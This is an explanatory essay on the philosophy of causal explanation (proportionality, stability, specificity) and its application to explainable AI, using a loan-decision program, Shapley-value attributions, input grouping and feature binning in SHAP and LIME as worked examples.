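In 2010 the philosopher Brad Weslake argued that a coarse explanation can be better than a fine one, even for someone who knows all of physics and can do any calculation, because the coarse one applies to more possible systems, including ones that would break the actual laws of nature. The ideal gas law, for example, would still hold if molecules obeyed Newton's mechanics instead of quantum mechanics.

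Woodward replies that the law would also hold if little men pushed the molecules around in the right way, and that this possibility does not help the law explain real gases. On his own account, any theory of molecules with certain general features leads to the gas law. Quantum mechanics has those features, so its other details are conditionally irrelevant. This seems to capture the appeal of Weslake's example, but it supports only the weaker conclusion.

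Another argument for coarse variables relies on *determinate* effects. Setting a variable to some value has a determinate effect if every way of doing so leads to the same outcome, or the same probability of each outcome. "Over 40%" has a determinate effect on whether there is an offer, but "over 30%" does not. On this approach, we should use the coarsest variable whose values all have determinate effects. This adapts Yablo's two conditions to variables and probabilities. A cause with a determinate effect is "enough", and choosing the coarsest one avoids detail that is not "required".

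The argument for choosing the coarsest variable resembles Blanchard's argument for "red". The claim about 40% implies that lowering the ratio from 46% to 12% would bring an offer, but the claim about 46% and 12% does not imply the claim about 40%.

But a list of the program's decisions at every ratio also implies the general claim about 40%, so the argument does not show that a coarse variable is better than a fine one with a complete rule. It gives us a reason to reject incomplete fine-grained claims, but (P*) already rules those out.

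### Measuring what a coarse variable keeps

In *Comparing Causes*, Pocheville, Griffiths and Stotz proposed a way to measure proportionality with information theory. As Gebharter and Eronen describe it, the most proportional description of a cause gives as much information as possible about the effect, while each value of the effect corresponds to as few values of the cause as possible. Gebharter and Eronen combine these aims in one score:

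proportionality = I(E; do(C)) / H(C, E)

The score divides the mutual information between the effect and interventions on the cause by the joint entropy, which is the uncertainty about cause and effect together. The score is 1 if the values of the cause and effect match one to one, and 0 if the cause gives no information about the effect. It equals 1 minus Bourrat's normalised score for one-to-one specificity.

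Gebharter and Eronen measure a cause's influence separately, by dividing the mutual information by H(E). This gives the share of the uncertainty about the effect that learning the cause removes.

Suppose we set the ratio equally often in each of ten bands, from 0–10% to 90–100%, and there is no bankruptcy. Four bands lead to an offer and six to a refusal, so the uncertainty about the outcome is:

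H(E) = −0.4 log₂ 0.4 − 0.6 log₂ 0.6 ≈ 0.97 bits

Knowing the band removes all of this uncertainty, and so does knowing whether the ratio is over 40%. Knowing whether it is over 30% removes only 0.56 bits and leaves an average of 0.41 bits. Ratios of 30% or lower always lead to an offer, but of the seven bands over 30%, one leads to an offer and six lead to a refusal.

| Description of the ratio | Information about refusal | Share of uncertainty removed | Proportionality score |
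|---|---|---|---|
| Which of the ten bands | 0.97 bits | 100% | 0.29 |
| Over 40% or not | 0.97 bits | 100% | 1 |
| Over 30% or not | 0.56 bits | 57% | 0.43 |

We can use the same numbers to test for conditional irrelevance. If we know whether the ratio is over 40%, learning the band adds no information about refusal, but if we know only whether it is over 30%, learning the band adds the missing 0.41 bits.

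A coarse variable can never carry more information than the fine variable it summarises, as long as we use the same interventions for both. If we set each of the ten bands equally often, they carry 0.97 bits, and the program refuses 60% of the time. If we instead set "over 40%" and "40% or lower" equally often, the coarse variable carries 1 bit, but only because the program now refuses 50% of the time. The ten bands also carry 1 bit if we match those frequencies, using each of the four lower bands 12.5% of the time and each of the six higher ones about 8.3%. *Measuring Causal Specificity* showed that any such measurement depends on the distribution of interventions.

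The table also shows why Gebharter and Eronen think proportionality is a poor argument for coarse explanations. "Over 30%" has a higher proportionality score than the ten bands, even though we cannot tell from it what happens at 35%. The bands score badly because many of them lead to the same outcome, and in this case that penalty outweighs the information we lose by using "over 30%".

In Gebharter and Eronen's example, there are four equally common brain states. Two of them produce one mental state, and the other two produce a second. Some effect follows the first mental state 50% or 80% of the time, depending on the brain state, and the second 20% of the time. The mental variable is slightly more proportional to the effect than the brain variable. But learning the mental state removes only about 16% of the uncertainty about the effect, while learning the brain state removes about 20%.

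Gebharter and Eronen conclude that a coarse explanation can't answer more what-if questions than one that cites the finer states underlying it. The coarse explanation can be equally good if conditional irrelevance holds, but they expect this to be less common than List and Menzies suggest. If two brain states realise the same mental state, but one leads to an effect with probability 0.70 and the other with probability 0.69, the difference between them is relevant to the effect, so conditional irrelevance fails.

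They also describe proportionality as "more or less irrelevant" to whether coarse explanations can stand on their own, because the measure of influence alone decides that. They disagree with Woodward less than this suggests, since their score follows (P), which asked for a one-to-one match, and Woodward had already dropped that requirement. They and Woodward agree that a coarse explanation can sometimes answer what-if questions as well as a fine one, but not better.

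### When the detail matters a little

If exact conditional irrelevance is rare, most coarse explanations leave out something that matters. Woodward accepts weaker versions of the condition, under which the omitted detail might matter only in exceptional cases or only for values we are unlikely to meet. We might also leave out a factor because its effect is too small to justify a more complicated explanation. This requires a judgment about how much complexity to accept, although the size of the effect is still a fact about the world.

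Kinney and Lombrozo argue in *Going Against the Grain of Proportionality* that people often go further and accept *lossy compression*, giving up some relevant information for a simpler description. Suppose smoking 20 Marlboros a day for ten years were slightly more likely to cause lung cancer than smoking another brand. A variable that separated the brands would then carry more information about cancer than "smoker or non-smoker". But someone who wants to avoid cancer should not smoke either brand, so they have no use for the extra information.

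Kinney (2018), in *Getting the details just right*, argues that the best amount of detail depends partly on the context and on what the audience cares about. Kinney (2019), in *On the Explanatory Depth and Pragmatic Value of Coarse-Grained, Probabilistic, Causal Explanations*, makes this idea measurable by asking how much someone would pay to learn a variable's value before choosing an action. If they would pay no more for the fine variable than for the coarse one, the coarse one is detailed enough for them.

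In the loan case, an applicant who can't afford a loan at 8% only needs to know whether their ratio is over 30% to decide whether to apply, because the offer they would get at a ratio of 35% would be too expensive to accept. They would gain nothing from learning the exact band, even though "over 30%" loses 0.41 bits of information about refusal. An applicant who could afford 8% would also want to know whether their ratio was over 40%.

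In a comment on the post by Kinney and Lombrozo, Woodward agrees that such trade-offs are common but distinguishes them from the gas case, where compression loses almost nothing. Woodward also separates two kinds of trade-off. We might give up detail to serve another general aim of causal reasoning, such as making a claim that applies to more situations, or to save time or memory. Woodward doubts that there is one correct way to make these trade-offs, and asks how much we would learn from a theory that assigned each person their own way of making them.

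This is a fair challenge to anyone who wants a general theory of granularity. It is less of a problem when we know which decision someone faces, because we can then work out what the extra detail is worth to them. Kinney and Lombrozo knew of no study that had directly tested whether people use lossy compression in general causal claims. In an article in *Cognitive Psychology*, they examine how people balance information against compression. To explain a toddler's tantrums, for instance, we could record how many minutes the child napped or only whether the child napped. On their account, the right choice depends on what the extra information is worth to us.

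### What the listener can do with an explanation

An explanation also has to be communicated. Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, measure how good an explanation is by how much it helps the listener, who is unsure about some causal facts and has to choose an action. The speaker knows the facts and picks a true causal claim by weighing how much it will improve the listener's choice against the effort of saying and understanding it. The listener then infers the facts from the speaker's choice of claim. The explanation's value is how much it raises the listener's expected reward.

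This model can explain why we prefer "red" to "scarlet". Bob has seen the pigeon peck at a scarlet target and wants to buy every colour of target that will make it peck. He doesn't know whether crimson or blue will work, so the pigeon might peck at scarlet alone, scarlet and crimson, scarlet and blue, or all three. It actually pecks at scarlet and crimson. If Alice says it pecked because the target was red, Bob can infer that crimson works. He can also infer that blue doesn't, since otherwise she would have said "because it was coloured". If she says "because it was scarlet", he will wrongly conclude that only scarlet works.

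If Bob initially thinks the four possibilities are equally likely, he has a one in four chance of guessing the right set of targets. After hearing "red", he is certain to choose the right set. If the right set is worth 1 and any other set 0, the explanation raises his expected payoff from 0.25 to 1, so it is worth 0.75.

The best granularity also depends partly on which words are available and how easy they are to say. If "scarlet or blue" is too clumsy to be worth saying, Bob can't tell from "scarlet" whether blue would also work, because Alice might have avoided the longer phrase.

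Two explanations can also carry the same amount of information and still differ in value. For example, a thatched house burns down during a drought, and Bob wants to know why because his own roof is thatched. He considers four possibilities: only the thatch mattered, only the drought mattered, the fire needed both, or either would have been enough. "Because the roof was thatched" rules out one of these possibilities, and so does "because there was a drought". But only the first explanation helps him decide whether to replace his roof.

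These results depend on what the listener wants, and Harding and colleagues accept that the best explanation for a listener with unusual aims may lack some of the usual virtues. The value of an explanation therefore depends on the listener, but its truth does not, because Alice can cite only actual causes whatever Bob wants.

### When the criteria conflict

Stability, specificity and proportionality can favour different explanations. Suppose the refused applicant is also considering two other lenders, whose programs are the same except that their limits are 35% and 45%. For an applicant with no recent bankruptcy, "a ratio of 35% or lower brings an offer" is true at all three lenders, so it is more stable than "a ratio of 40% or lower brings an offer". But at the original lender the claim about 40% is more proportional, because the claim about 35% leaves out the offers that the lender makes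 to applicants with ratios between 35% and 40%.

The conflict arises only if the applicant wants advice about what to do next as well as an explanation of last week's refusal. The answer then depends on where they plan to apply. Someone who will reapply to the same lender should aim for 40%, while someone who may try all three should aim for 35%.

Specifying the explanandum can also settle a conflict between specificity and proportionality, since fine control over the interest rate is irrelevant to someone asking only why there was no offer. If the finer detail is conditionally irrelevant to the outcome in question, we can leave it out without losing anything. If it isn't, we have to decide how much the lost information matters. Harding and colleagues note that philosophers of science have suggested there may be no privileged way to weigh explanatory virtues, so it makes sense to decide by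 asking what the explanation is for.

When the speaker doesn't know what an explanation is for, Harding and colleagues propose a "manipulation game", in which the listener picks one variable to change. A variable's score is the probability, across the possible background conditions, that changing it could change the outcome. Suppose 10% of applicants have a recent bankruptcy and 60% have a ratio over 40%, independently of each other. The ratio scores 0.9, because it makes a difference whenever there is no bankruptcy. Bankruptcy scores 0.4, because it makes a difference only when the ratio is 40% or lower.

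More stable variables score higher in the game, but finer control doesn't raise the score. The exact ratio and "over 40% or not" both score 0.9, so we can't use the scores to decide how much detail to give. Harding and colleagues suggest extending the game to cover a wider range of what-if questions.

They also allow a speaker who can list the listener's possible decisions to weight each one by how likely it is. A lender that sends the same kind of letter to every refused applicant could weight the applicants' likely plans in this way. This favours a letter that states both the exact ratio and the limit, because it serves applicants with different plans and is only a few words longer.

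## Do these criteria apply to the output of a computer model?

The lending program is easy to explain because anyone can read its rules. A neural network that labels photographs or predicts which borrowers will default may compute its output from millions of numbers, and reading them would not show why it gave a particular answer. Buijsman (2022), in *Defining Explanation and Explanatory Depth in XAI*, argues that Woodward's theory of explanation applies to such models too. ("XAI" stands for explainable artificial intelligence.)

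### Three standards for a deeper explanation

For Buijsman, an explanation of an output is a generalisation about how the model's outputs change with its inputs. As in Woodward's theory, the generalisation must be roughly right about the actual input and at least one input that leads to a different output. "The program refuses anyone with a ratio over 40% and makes everyone else an offer" meets this condition if we ignore bankruptcy.

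A single what-if claim, such as "an income of 5,750 would have brought an offer", does not qualify as an explanation on its own. Buijsman thinks that such claims explain only when they suggest a general rule, and that people may infer the wrong one. For example, if a baseball breaks a window, the window would have survived had the Earth been much heavier, because the ball would have fallen short. But this doesn't explain the break to someone who knows nothing about gravity.

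Some experimental evidence supports giving people rules. Buijsman cites a study by van der Waa and colleagues of a system that recommends insulin doses. People who saw a rule were better than people who saw no explanation at identifying the factor that mattered, but no better at predicting the system's behaviour. People who saw two what-if examples with each decision did no better than people who saw no explanation at either task.

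A table of the model's output for every possible input would also satisfy the definition, and it would never be wrong. To explain why we prefer a shorter explanation, Buijsman proposes that an explanation is deeper if its variables are more abstract, its scope is broader or its predictions are more accurate.

One variable is more *abstract* than another if its actual value follows from the other's actual value, but not vice versa. Suppose an image classifier labelled a photo of a dragonfly on a yellow shovel "banana", but labelled it correctly when the shovel was red or blue. "The image is mostly yellow" is more abstract than a list of the yellow pixels, and it probably applies to other images that the classifier would mislabel. To avoid lumped variables, Buijsman adds Blanchard's principle that an explanation should leave out circumstances that made no difference in the case being explained.

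An explanation has more *breadth* if it also applies to other models. One classifier recognised the tench, a fish that anglers like to be photographed with, by the fingers holding it. Fingers were strongly correlated with tench in the training data, so relying on them was an easy way to improve accuracy. The same kind of explanation applies to a hiring system that rejects women for engineering jobs. It also suggests fixing the classifier by adding photos of tench without fingers to the training data.

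*Accuracy* is how closely the generalisation predicts the outputs of the models it covers.

### How the standards match proportionality and stability

Proportionality corresponds to abstractness and accuracy together. "Over 30%" is more abstract than "over 40%", since every ratio over 40% is also over 30%. But it is inaccurate, because ratios from 31% to 40% lead to offers. "Over 40%" is the most abstract cut-off that is still accurate.

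Buijsman prefers abstract variables, while Woodward's (P*) only permits them, so the match is not exact. An exact ratio with a complete rule is as good as "over 40%" on Woodward's view but worse on Buijsman's. Buijsman's main reason for this preference is that abstract variables cover more what-if cases, but here they don't. A better reason is that they give people less to keep track of.

Breadth resembles stability, but it includes changes to the model as well as to the other inputs. The claim that a ratio over 40% leads to refusal is stable because it holds whatever the applicant's payments are. To have breadth, it would also have to hold for other lenders, whose rules don't help explain why this program refused this applicant. Buijsman accepts that only relevant models should count but doesn't specify which ones are relevant.

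Breadth across models seems more useful for explaining why training produced a certain kind of model than for explaining why a model gave one output. Yao (2021), in *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*, separates these questions by what we would change to get a different result. We change the input to get a different output, and we can change the training data to alter how the model classifies in general.

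None of the three standards corresponds directly to either of Woodward's two kinds of specificity. A generalisation that links each ratio band to an interest rate would do better on accuracy than one based only on whether the application was complete, but it would get no separate credit for offering finer control.

### An explanation game

Watson and Floridi's *The Explanation Game* also starts from Woodward's theory, but adds the person who wants the explanation. In their game, Alice wants to know why a model gave her a particular output. Bob, who can run the model on any input, builds a simpler model of it in terms that she understands. She asks him what-if questions until she can answer them herself.

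The game gives each explanation three scores. Accuracy depends on how often Bob's model disagrees with the original, simplicity on how often Alice's predictions disagree with Bob's model, and relevance on how much she can expect to gain from the action she then chooses. An explanation is optimal if no other explanation does better on one score without doing worse on another.

Watson and Floridi illustrate relevance with a bank that lends to anyone who is white or wealthy. Alice, who is neither, has been refused a loan and is deciding whether to sue. "You were refused because you are not wealthy" and "you were refused because you are not white" are equally simple, and each correctly predicts the bank's decision for three of the four combinations of race and wealth. But only racial discrimination is illegal. With the values that Watson and Floridi assign, suing has an expected value of −0.4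 after the first explanation and 4.4 after the second, so the second is more relevant.

Stability, specificity and proportionality cannot distinguish between these two explanations, because race and wealth play the same role in the bank's rule. But (P*) favours a third, "the bank refuses anyone who is neither white nor wealthy". This explanation is correct in every case, is hardly longer, and gives Alice the information she needs. Relevance therefore matters most when the full rule is too complicated to give.

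Watson and Floridi, unlike Buijsman, consider only one model at a time. They also leave the choice of granularity to Alice, who must state a "level of abstraction" at the start, although she can revise it in later rounds. They think explanations at different levels may not be comparable. Their framework therefore helps less with the vertical choice, which proportionality addresses.

Watson and Floridi point out that models are in some ways easier to explain than nature. Only the inputs affect a trained model's output, and the same inputs normally give the same output, which they call precision. Precision differs from stability, because even a perfectly precise program can have an unstable income cut-off. Since a model's other inputs are its only background conditions, anyone who can run it can test stability directly by changing them.

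### Causes of the output and causes in the world

Explanations of a model's output concern what makes the model produce it, which may differ from what causes the thing the model predicts. A flagpole's height explains the length of its shadow. But Buijsman notes that if a program calculates the height from the shadow, the shadow's length explains the program's output.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, distinguish an object's true features from the inputs given to the model. Suppose a program copies its first input, which is 0 or 1, and ignores its second. In the population, the two inputs are always equal, and both are 1 in half of the cases. The second input then predicts the output perfectly, but changing it alone doesn't affect the output, just as moving a barometer's needle doesn't cause a storm.

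When both inputs are 1, the output is 0.5 above average. One method estimates each input's contribution, called its *attribution*, by filling in the other input with the values that usually accompany it. Both inputs then get an attribution of 0.25. A second method changes the inputs independently and gives 0.5 to the first input and 0 to the second. Janzing and colleagues defend the second method because the first method gives credit to the second input, which the program does not use.

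*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) instead includes real-world causal relationships between the features. In the loan case, bankruptcy can cancel debts and so reduce monthly payments. If we include this relationship, a recent bankruptcy affects the program's decision both by triggering a refusal and by lowering the ratio. If we leave it out, only the first effect counts. Leaving such relationships out is better for explaining how the program treated an application, while including them is better for predicting what would happen if the applicant's circumstances changed.

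Neither approach explains why borrowers default. Suppose a past bankruptcy predicts default only because irregular work leads to both. Deleting the bankruptcy from an applicant's record could then change the program's decision without making the applicant more likely to repay. Similarly, "over 40%" is proportional to refusal because the lender chose that limit, but the risk of default may rise gradually with the ratio, without a jump at 40%.

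### Are a model's inputs causes at all?

In *Machine Learning models as Mathematics*, Buijsman later argued that explanations of model outputs are not causal. A trained model is a mathematical function fitted to data. It is also software that can run on many computers, and a faulty computer can run it incorrectly, so it isn't identical to the physical process in any one of them. Events in a computer chip cause other events, but Buijsman thinks people who want to understand a model are asking about the function, which doesn't cause anything.

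The output still depends on the input. Buijsman removes the word "cause" from Woodward's four requirements for interventions and finds that a change of input can meet them all. For example, the change overrides whatever would normally have set the input, and it affects the output only through the function.

The harder problem is why inputs explain outputs and not the reverse. If someone without a recent bankruptcy gets a rate of 7%, we can work out that their ratio was over 20% and up to 30%, but the rate doesn't explain the ratio. Some philosophers answer that only reasoning from input to output gives a definite result, since many ratios lead to 7%. Buijsman objects that existing methods can find the single closest input that would produce a chosen output, and appeals instead to the order in which a program runs. Overwriting the interest rate at the end of a run wouldn't change the ratio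 the program had already calculated.

This answer relies on causation in actual runs of the program, so it is closer to the earlier view than it looks. The refused applicant is also asking about an actual run, in which a computer received two numbers and issued a refusal. If the computer worked properly, the causal and mathematical explanations use the same ratio and limit. They differ if a memory fault turned a ratio of 38% into 46%, because the function gives an offer at 38% and so cannot explain the refusal.

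If we accept the mathematical view, an "intervention" is only an evaluation of the function at another input. Proportionality still applies unchanged, since we can check which ratios lead to which decisions. Specificity also applies, but its measures need a probability distribution over the inputs. The function doesn't provide one, so we would have to get it from another source, such as the lender's actual applicants.

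Stability applies only in part. We can still vary the other inputs to test whether the claim about 40% holds, but we can't vary the lender's limit, because a function with a different limit is a different function. To do that, we would have to treat the limit as another input, much as Buijsman's standard of breadth treats the model itself as a variable.

### When a change to a coarse variable is ambiguous

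Whether or not inputs are causes, a change to a coarse variable can be ambiguous, as with total cholesterol, where different mixes of the protective and harmful kinds give the same total. Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, work through this case with made-up figures. They also consider a second case, in which only the total matters:

| Protective kind | Harmful kind | Total | Risk of heart disease | Risk if only the total matters |
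|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | 40% | 10% |
| high | low | medium | 10% | 30% |
| low | high | medium | 80% | 30% |
| high | high | high | 30% | 80% |

In the first case, setting the total to medium produces a risk of either 10% or 80%. The average risk in the imaginary population is about 48%, so the change could lower or raise the risk. Observing people who already have a medium total would not show which, because about 61% of them have heart disease but no individual has a 61% risk.

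Spirtes and Scheines say that, if we know nothing more, the most informative answer is the whole range of possible effects. A randomised trial would hide this range because it would give only one number.

In the second case, setting the total to medium has a determinate effect on heart disease, because the mix of the two kinds is conditionally irrelevant to it. The same change would still have an ambiguous effect on a disease that depended only on the protective kind.

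Dong calls an intervention well-defined for a study if the effect is reasonably determinate under ideal interventions and researchers can work out that effect from the intervention they actually have. Total cholesterol fails the first requirement. Holding the protective kind fixed would not solve this, because changing the total would then just mean changing the harmful kind.

Obesity may fail only the second. People can lose weight by exercising or by eating less, but exercise also affects mortality in other ways, so trials of the two methods may give different estimates of the effect of obesity. Dong argues that researchers need not give up the variable if they can correct for these side effects. Obesity may be a more proportional cause of some health outcomes than diet or exercise. Dong also accepts some ambiguity in a coarse variable if the variable is easier to measure or applies more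 widely.

### Two ways to lower a debt ratio

The refused applicant could lower their ratio to 40% through either payments or income. Compare the original program with one that also refuses anyone whose income is below 5,500:

| Situation | Payments | Income | Ratio | Original program | Program with an income minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 2,300 | 5,000 | 46% | refusal | refusal |
| Lower payments | 2,000 | 5,000 | 40% | loan at 8% | refusal |
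| Higher income | 2,300 | 5,750 | 40% | loan at 8% | loan at 8% |

For the original program, "lower your ratio to 40%" is good advice however the applicant follows it. With the income minimum, an applicant who followed that advice by paying off debts would get another refusal. Citing income as well as the ratio removes the ambiguity, because those two numbers determine payments.

*Abstracting Causal Models* (2018) gives a general condition for combining variables: they must "work the same way" under the interventions we allow. This helps fill the gap in Woodward's account of when we may merge variables that can change independently. For the original program, we can merge payments and income into a ratio, but for the other program we also need income as a separate variable.

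Whether the condition holds depends on which interventions we allow. *A Unified Theory of Scale* (2026) proves a result of this kind for averages. Suppose one extra unit of spending improves some outcome by 1 in one district and by 3 in another of the same size. If each district gets one more unit, the average outcome improves by 2. If one district gets both units, average spending rises by the same amount, but the average outcome improves by 1 or 3, depending on which district gets them. The effect of raising average spending is determinate if we allow only equal increases. Similarly, if the applicant can change only their payments, the effect of lowering the ratio is determinate even with the income minimum, because lowering it never brings an offer.

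*Phenomenological Causality* (2022) doubts that everyday coarse variables often meet any such condition, because so much depends on how people change them. This is less of a problem for a model, since we can run it on different inputs and compare the results. But a model's coarse variables can still fail this check. Watson and Floridi's guarantee that their game will reach an optimal explanation holds only if every change to Bob's coarse variables has a uniquely identifiable effect. Removing part of a photograph may not meet this requirement, because blurring the part and painting it grey can lead to different outputs.

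An applicant could also lower their ratio by going bankrupt, if this cancelled most of their debts. The original program would still refuse them, because of the bankruptcy. Like exercise in the obesity case, bankruptcy affects the outcome by a second route. This doesn't make the ratio a bad variable, but anyone who advises applicants to lower it should warn them against using bankruptcy to do so.

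Two changes that have the same effect on the program can have different effects in the world. Someone who uses all their savings to pay off a debt may have nothing left for an emergency, while someone who gets a raise keeps their savings. So lowering the ratio to 40% can have a determinate effect on the original program's decision but an ambiguous effect on the risk of default.

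## Should a decision be explained by raw inputs or by groups of them?

The lending program receives payments and income as separate inputs and calculates their ratio itself. Tools for explaining models usually give each raw input its own attribution. Someone has to decide whether payments and income should each get an attribution or share one. That choice can also change the attributions of other inputs.

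### How the Shapley value divides credit

Many of these tools use the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort among the "players" who contributed. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes a player's Shapley value as a weighted average of what that player adds to every subset of the others.

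To apply this to a model, we need a comparison case. We switch the inputs one at a time from the comparison's values to the applicant's, and give each input credit for any change in the output when its turn comes. Its Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, and v(S) is the output when only the inputs in the set S have the applicant's values. The sum runs over every set S that leaves out input i, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

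We compare the refused applicant, who has payments of 2,300 and an income of 5,000, with someone who has payments of 1,500 and an income of 6,000. The comparison applicant's ratio is 25%, so the program offers them a loan. Neither has a recent bankruptcy, so bankruptcy gets 0. We count a refusal as 1 and an offer as 0.

| Order of switching | Ratio after the first switch | Ratio after the second switch | Input that gets the credit |
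|---|---|---|---|
| Payments, then income | 38% (offer) | 46% (refusal) | income |
| Income, then payments | 30% (offer) | 46% (refusal) | payments |

Payments and income therefore get 0.5 each.

A grouped Shapley value uses the same formula but treats each group as one player. *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) explains that the inputs in a group always switch together, and that the groups' values add up to the difference between the two outputs. Switching payments and income together takes the ratio directly from 25% to 46%, so the pair gets a value of 1.

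### Merging inputs is not the same as adding them up

In that case, the pair's attribution equals the sum of the two separate ones, but this is not always true. Suppose an outcome needs A, B and C together. Whichever input switches last gets the credit, and each is last in a third of the orders, so each gets 1/3. If we merge A and B, only two inputs remain, and the pair gets 1/2 instead of 2/3. C's share rises from 1/3 to 1/2, although nothing about C or the model has changed. *False name manipulations in weighted voting games* (2009) gives the general rule that if an outcome needs all n players, each gets 1/n, but if k of them merge, the merged player gets 1/(n − k + 1).

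Merging can also raise a group's share. Take a second refused applicant, who has the same payments and income as the first but also a recent bankruptcy. Either the ratio or the bankruptcy would have been enough for a refusal. Against the same comparison applicant, the attributions are:

| How payments and income enter | Bankruptcy | Payments and income |
|---|---|---|
| Separately | 2/3 | 1/3 (1/6 each) |
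| As one input | 1/2 | 1/2 |

When the inputs are separate, bankruptcy gets the credit in two thirds of the orders. It doesn't in the other third, because payments and income have both switched before it.

The two rows are equally accurate. The same what-if claims about the program are true in both, but the Shapley value adds a rule for sharing credit, and that rule depends on the number of players. *Dimensions of Power* (Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) therefore warns against comparing scores from different groupings.

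In *Sequential Elimination and Union Shapley Value for Group Assessment in Coalitional Games*, Kępczyński and Skibski (2025) defend a third way to value a group. They remove its members one at a time and add up the value each has when it is removed. If an outcome needs A, B and C, then A is worth 1/3. Once A is removed, B adds nothing, so A and B together are worth only 1/3.

Their argument for sequential removal uses an example with four players. A and B together produce one unit of a good, and C and D together produce another. Adding and merging both assign a value of 1 to the pair A and B and to the pair A and C. But removing A and B stops the production of one unit, while removing A and C stops both. Sequential removal reflects this difference by assigning 1/2 to the first pair and 1 to the second.

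Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021), in *groupShapley*, prove that adding and merging agree if the model's output is a sum of separate contributions from each group and the groups are statistically independent. They note that real cases rarely meet both conditions.

### Which unit do the three criteria favour?

Stability favours the pair in the original lending program. The separate attributions depend heavily on the comparison applicant, even if we consider only people who received an offer and had no recent bankruptcy:

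| Comparison applicant | Payments | Income | The pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments 1,500, income 6,000 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Payments 1,500, income 5,500 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Payments 2,100, income 6,000 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The pair gets 1 against every such applicant, because nothing else about the two people could explain the different decisions. Repeated runs can also explain the same output differently if they use different comparison data (*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, 2026).

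Proportionality also favours combining payments and income, since they affect this program only through their ratio. Explaining the refusal by the ratio does better under Woodward's condition (P*) than scoring the two inputs as a pair. An applicant who is told "the ratio was over 40%" learns that the program divides payments by income and that the limit is 40%, which they couldn't learn from being told that the pair scored 1.

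Grouping becomes a problem when one input has an effect of its own. The earlier program that also refuses anyone with an income below 5,500 is an example. Income gets a score of 1 and payments get 0 against the first comparison applicant in the table, because switching income alone brings a refusal. The pair still gets 1, as it did for the original program. Someone who saw only the pair's score could not tell that lowering their payments would not help.

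Specificity gives another reason to keep some inputs apart. A group called "finances" that contained both the ratio and the bankruptcy record would combine an input that adjusts the outcome by degrees with one that only turns it on or off. The group's score would not show which of them controls the interest rate.

An explanation can sometimes keep both the groups and the raw inputs. The Owen value first divides credit between groups, then divides each group's share among its members. For the applicant with a recent bankruptcy, it gives 1/2 to bankruptcy and 1/4 each to payments and income. In their survey, Naudot and colleagues apply it to a fraud detector in which a mismatched location, a foreign internet address and VPN use are all signs of a suspicious login. The three signals share credit as one kind of evidence, but an investigator can still see how much each contributed.

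Naudot and colleagues recommend treating inputs as a single unit only if the group is a "real semantic or operational unit". This is sensible but vague. The test for merging payments and income into a ratio is more precise, because it requires all payment and income values that give the same ratio to lead to the same decision.

### What happens when we put ages into bins?

Developers often change a single input's granularity, for example by sorting ages into bins. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, studied how this affects SHAP, a popular tool that estimates Shapley values. They used US census data from Virginia to train some classifiers to predict whether each of 46,144 people earned over $50,000, and others to predict whether each of 25,524 people had public health insurance.

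In their first set of experiments, they trained a new classifier each time they changed the bins. For some people, age moved by as many as 20 places in the importance ranking. When age had been the most important input, it often fell by three to five places. But a classifier that receives only broad age bins may really use age less, so these results are not evidence that the explanations were wrong. The income data also had only eight inputs, so the ranking must have counted the categories within some inputs separately, which makes a move of 20 places less dramatic than it sounds.

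The researchers also changed the bins without retraining the classifier. For one person in the income data, age was the most important input, with an attribution of 0.99. When they sorted ages into 12 equally wide bins and used the median age in each bin, the attribution fell to 0.37 and age became the fifth most important input.

Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, shows that, for SHAP, putting ages into bins before they reach a fixed model is mathematically equivalent to rounding the ages of the person and the comparison group, then explaining the original model's output. The explanation may therefore be correct for someone whose age is slightly different from the person's actual age.

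A lending program that receives the ratio directly shows how much this can matter. Suppose we compare ratios of 46% and 25%, and replace each ratio with the midpoint of its bin:

| Bins | 46% becomes | 25% becomes | Attribution of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% (refusal) | 25% (offer) | 1 |
| Up to 40%, over 40% | 70% (refusal) | 20% (offer) | 1 |
| Up to 50%, over 50% | 25% (offer) | 25% (offer) | 0 |

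The first pair of bins is harmless because, once we know which bin an applicant is in, any further detail about them is irrelevant to whether the program refuses them. The second pair puts applicants the program would refuse in the same bin as applicants who would get an offer.

Patel measured the effect using a model that predicts income from 1994 US census data. Patel kept the model fixed, sorted ages into three, five or ten bins in two different ways, and explained the outputs for the same 120 people each time. Patel also reran the tools unchanged to see how much the attributions varied by chance.

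With SHAP, the typical change in age's attribution exceeded this random variation under all six binning schemes, by factors of 2.4 to 59. With LIME, a tool that fits a simple model to outputs near the case in question, the change exceeded random variation under only two of the six. LIME's attributions varied more between runs, which makes a real change harder to detect, so this result does not mean that LIME is more reliable.

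After binning, the model's decision changed for at most 5.8% of people, while between 45% and 94% kept the same decision but had a large change in SHAP's attribution for age. The inputs' importance rankings hardly changed, and the top three were typically the same as before.

These results suggest that the large drops Hwang and colleagues found may not be typical. But Patel studied only one input, one dataset and one kind of model, and kept each category as a single input instead of ranking its parts separately. Bins may not matter much for a shortlist of important inputs, but they should concern anyone who wants to know exactly how much age contributed.

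### Encoded categories and pieces of text

Many models cannot use a category like "occupation" directly, so developers replace it with a yes-or-no column for each possible occupation. This one-hot encoding turns one input into many, and Patel notes that occupation alone would get 15 separate attributions in the census data. If a tool changes the columns independently, it will also produce records of people with two occupations or none.

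The resulting explanations can be strange. Hwang and colleagues describe a medical model with one column for "smoker" and another for "non-smoker". An explanation might attribute a patient's low risk of lung cancer partly to being a non-smoker and partly to not being a smoker.

*On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) calls it a "common misconception" that the attributions of several columns can be added up to get the attribution of the group. Suppose a program refuses applicants who rent their home and have a ratio over 40%, and it checks both that the "renter" column is yes and that the "owner" column is no. If we compare a refused renter with a homeowner who has a low ratio, the refusal needs all three inputs, so each gets 1/3 and the two housing columns add up to 2/3. If housing were a single input, it would get 1/2.

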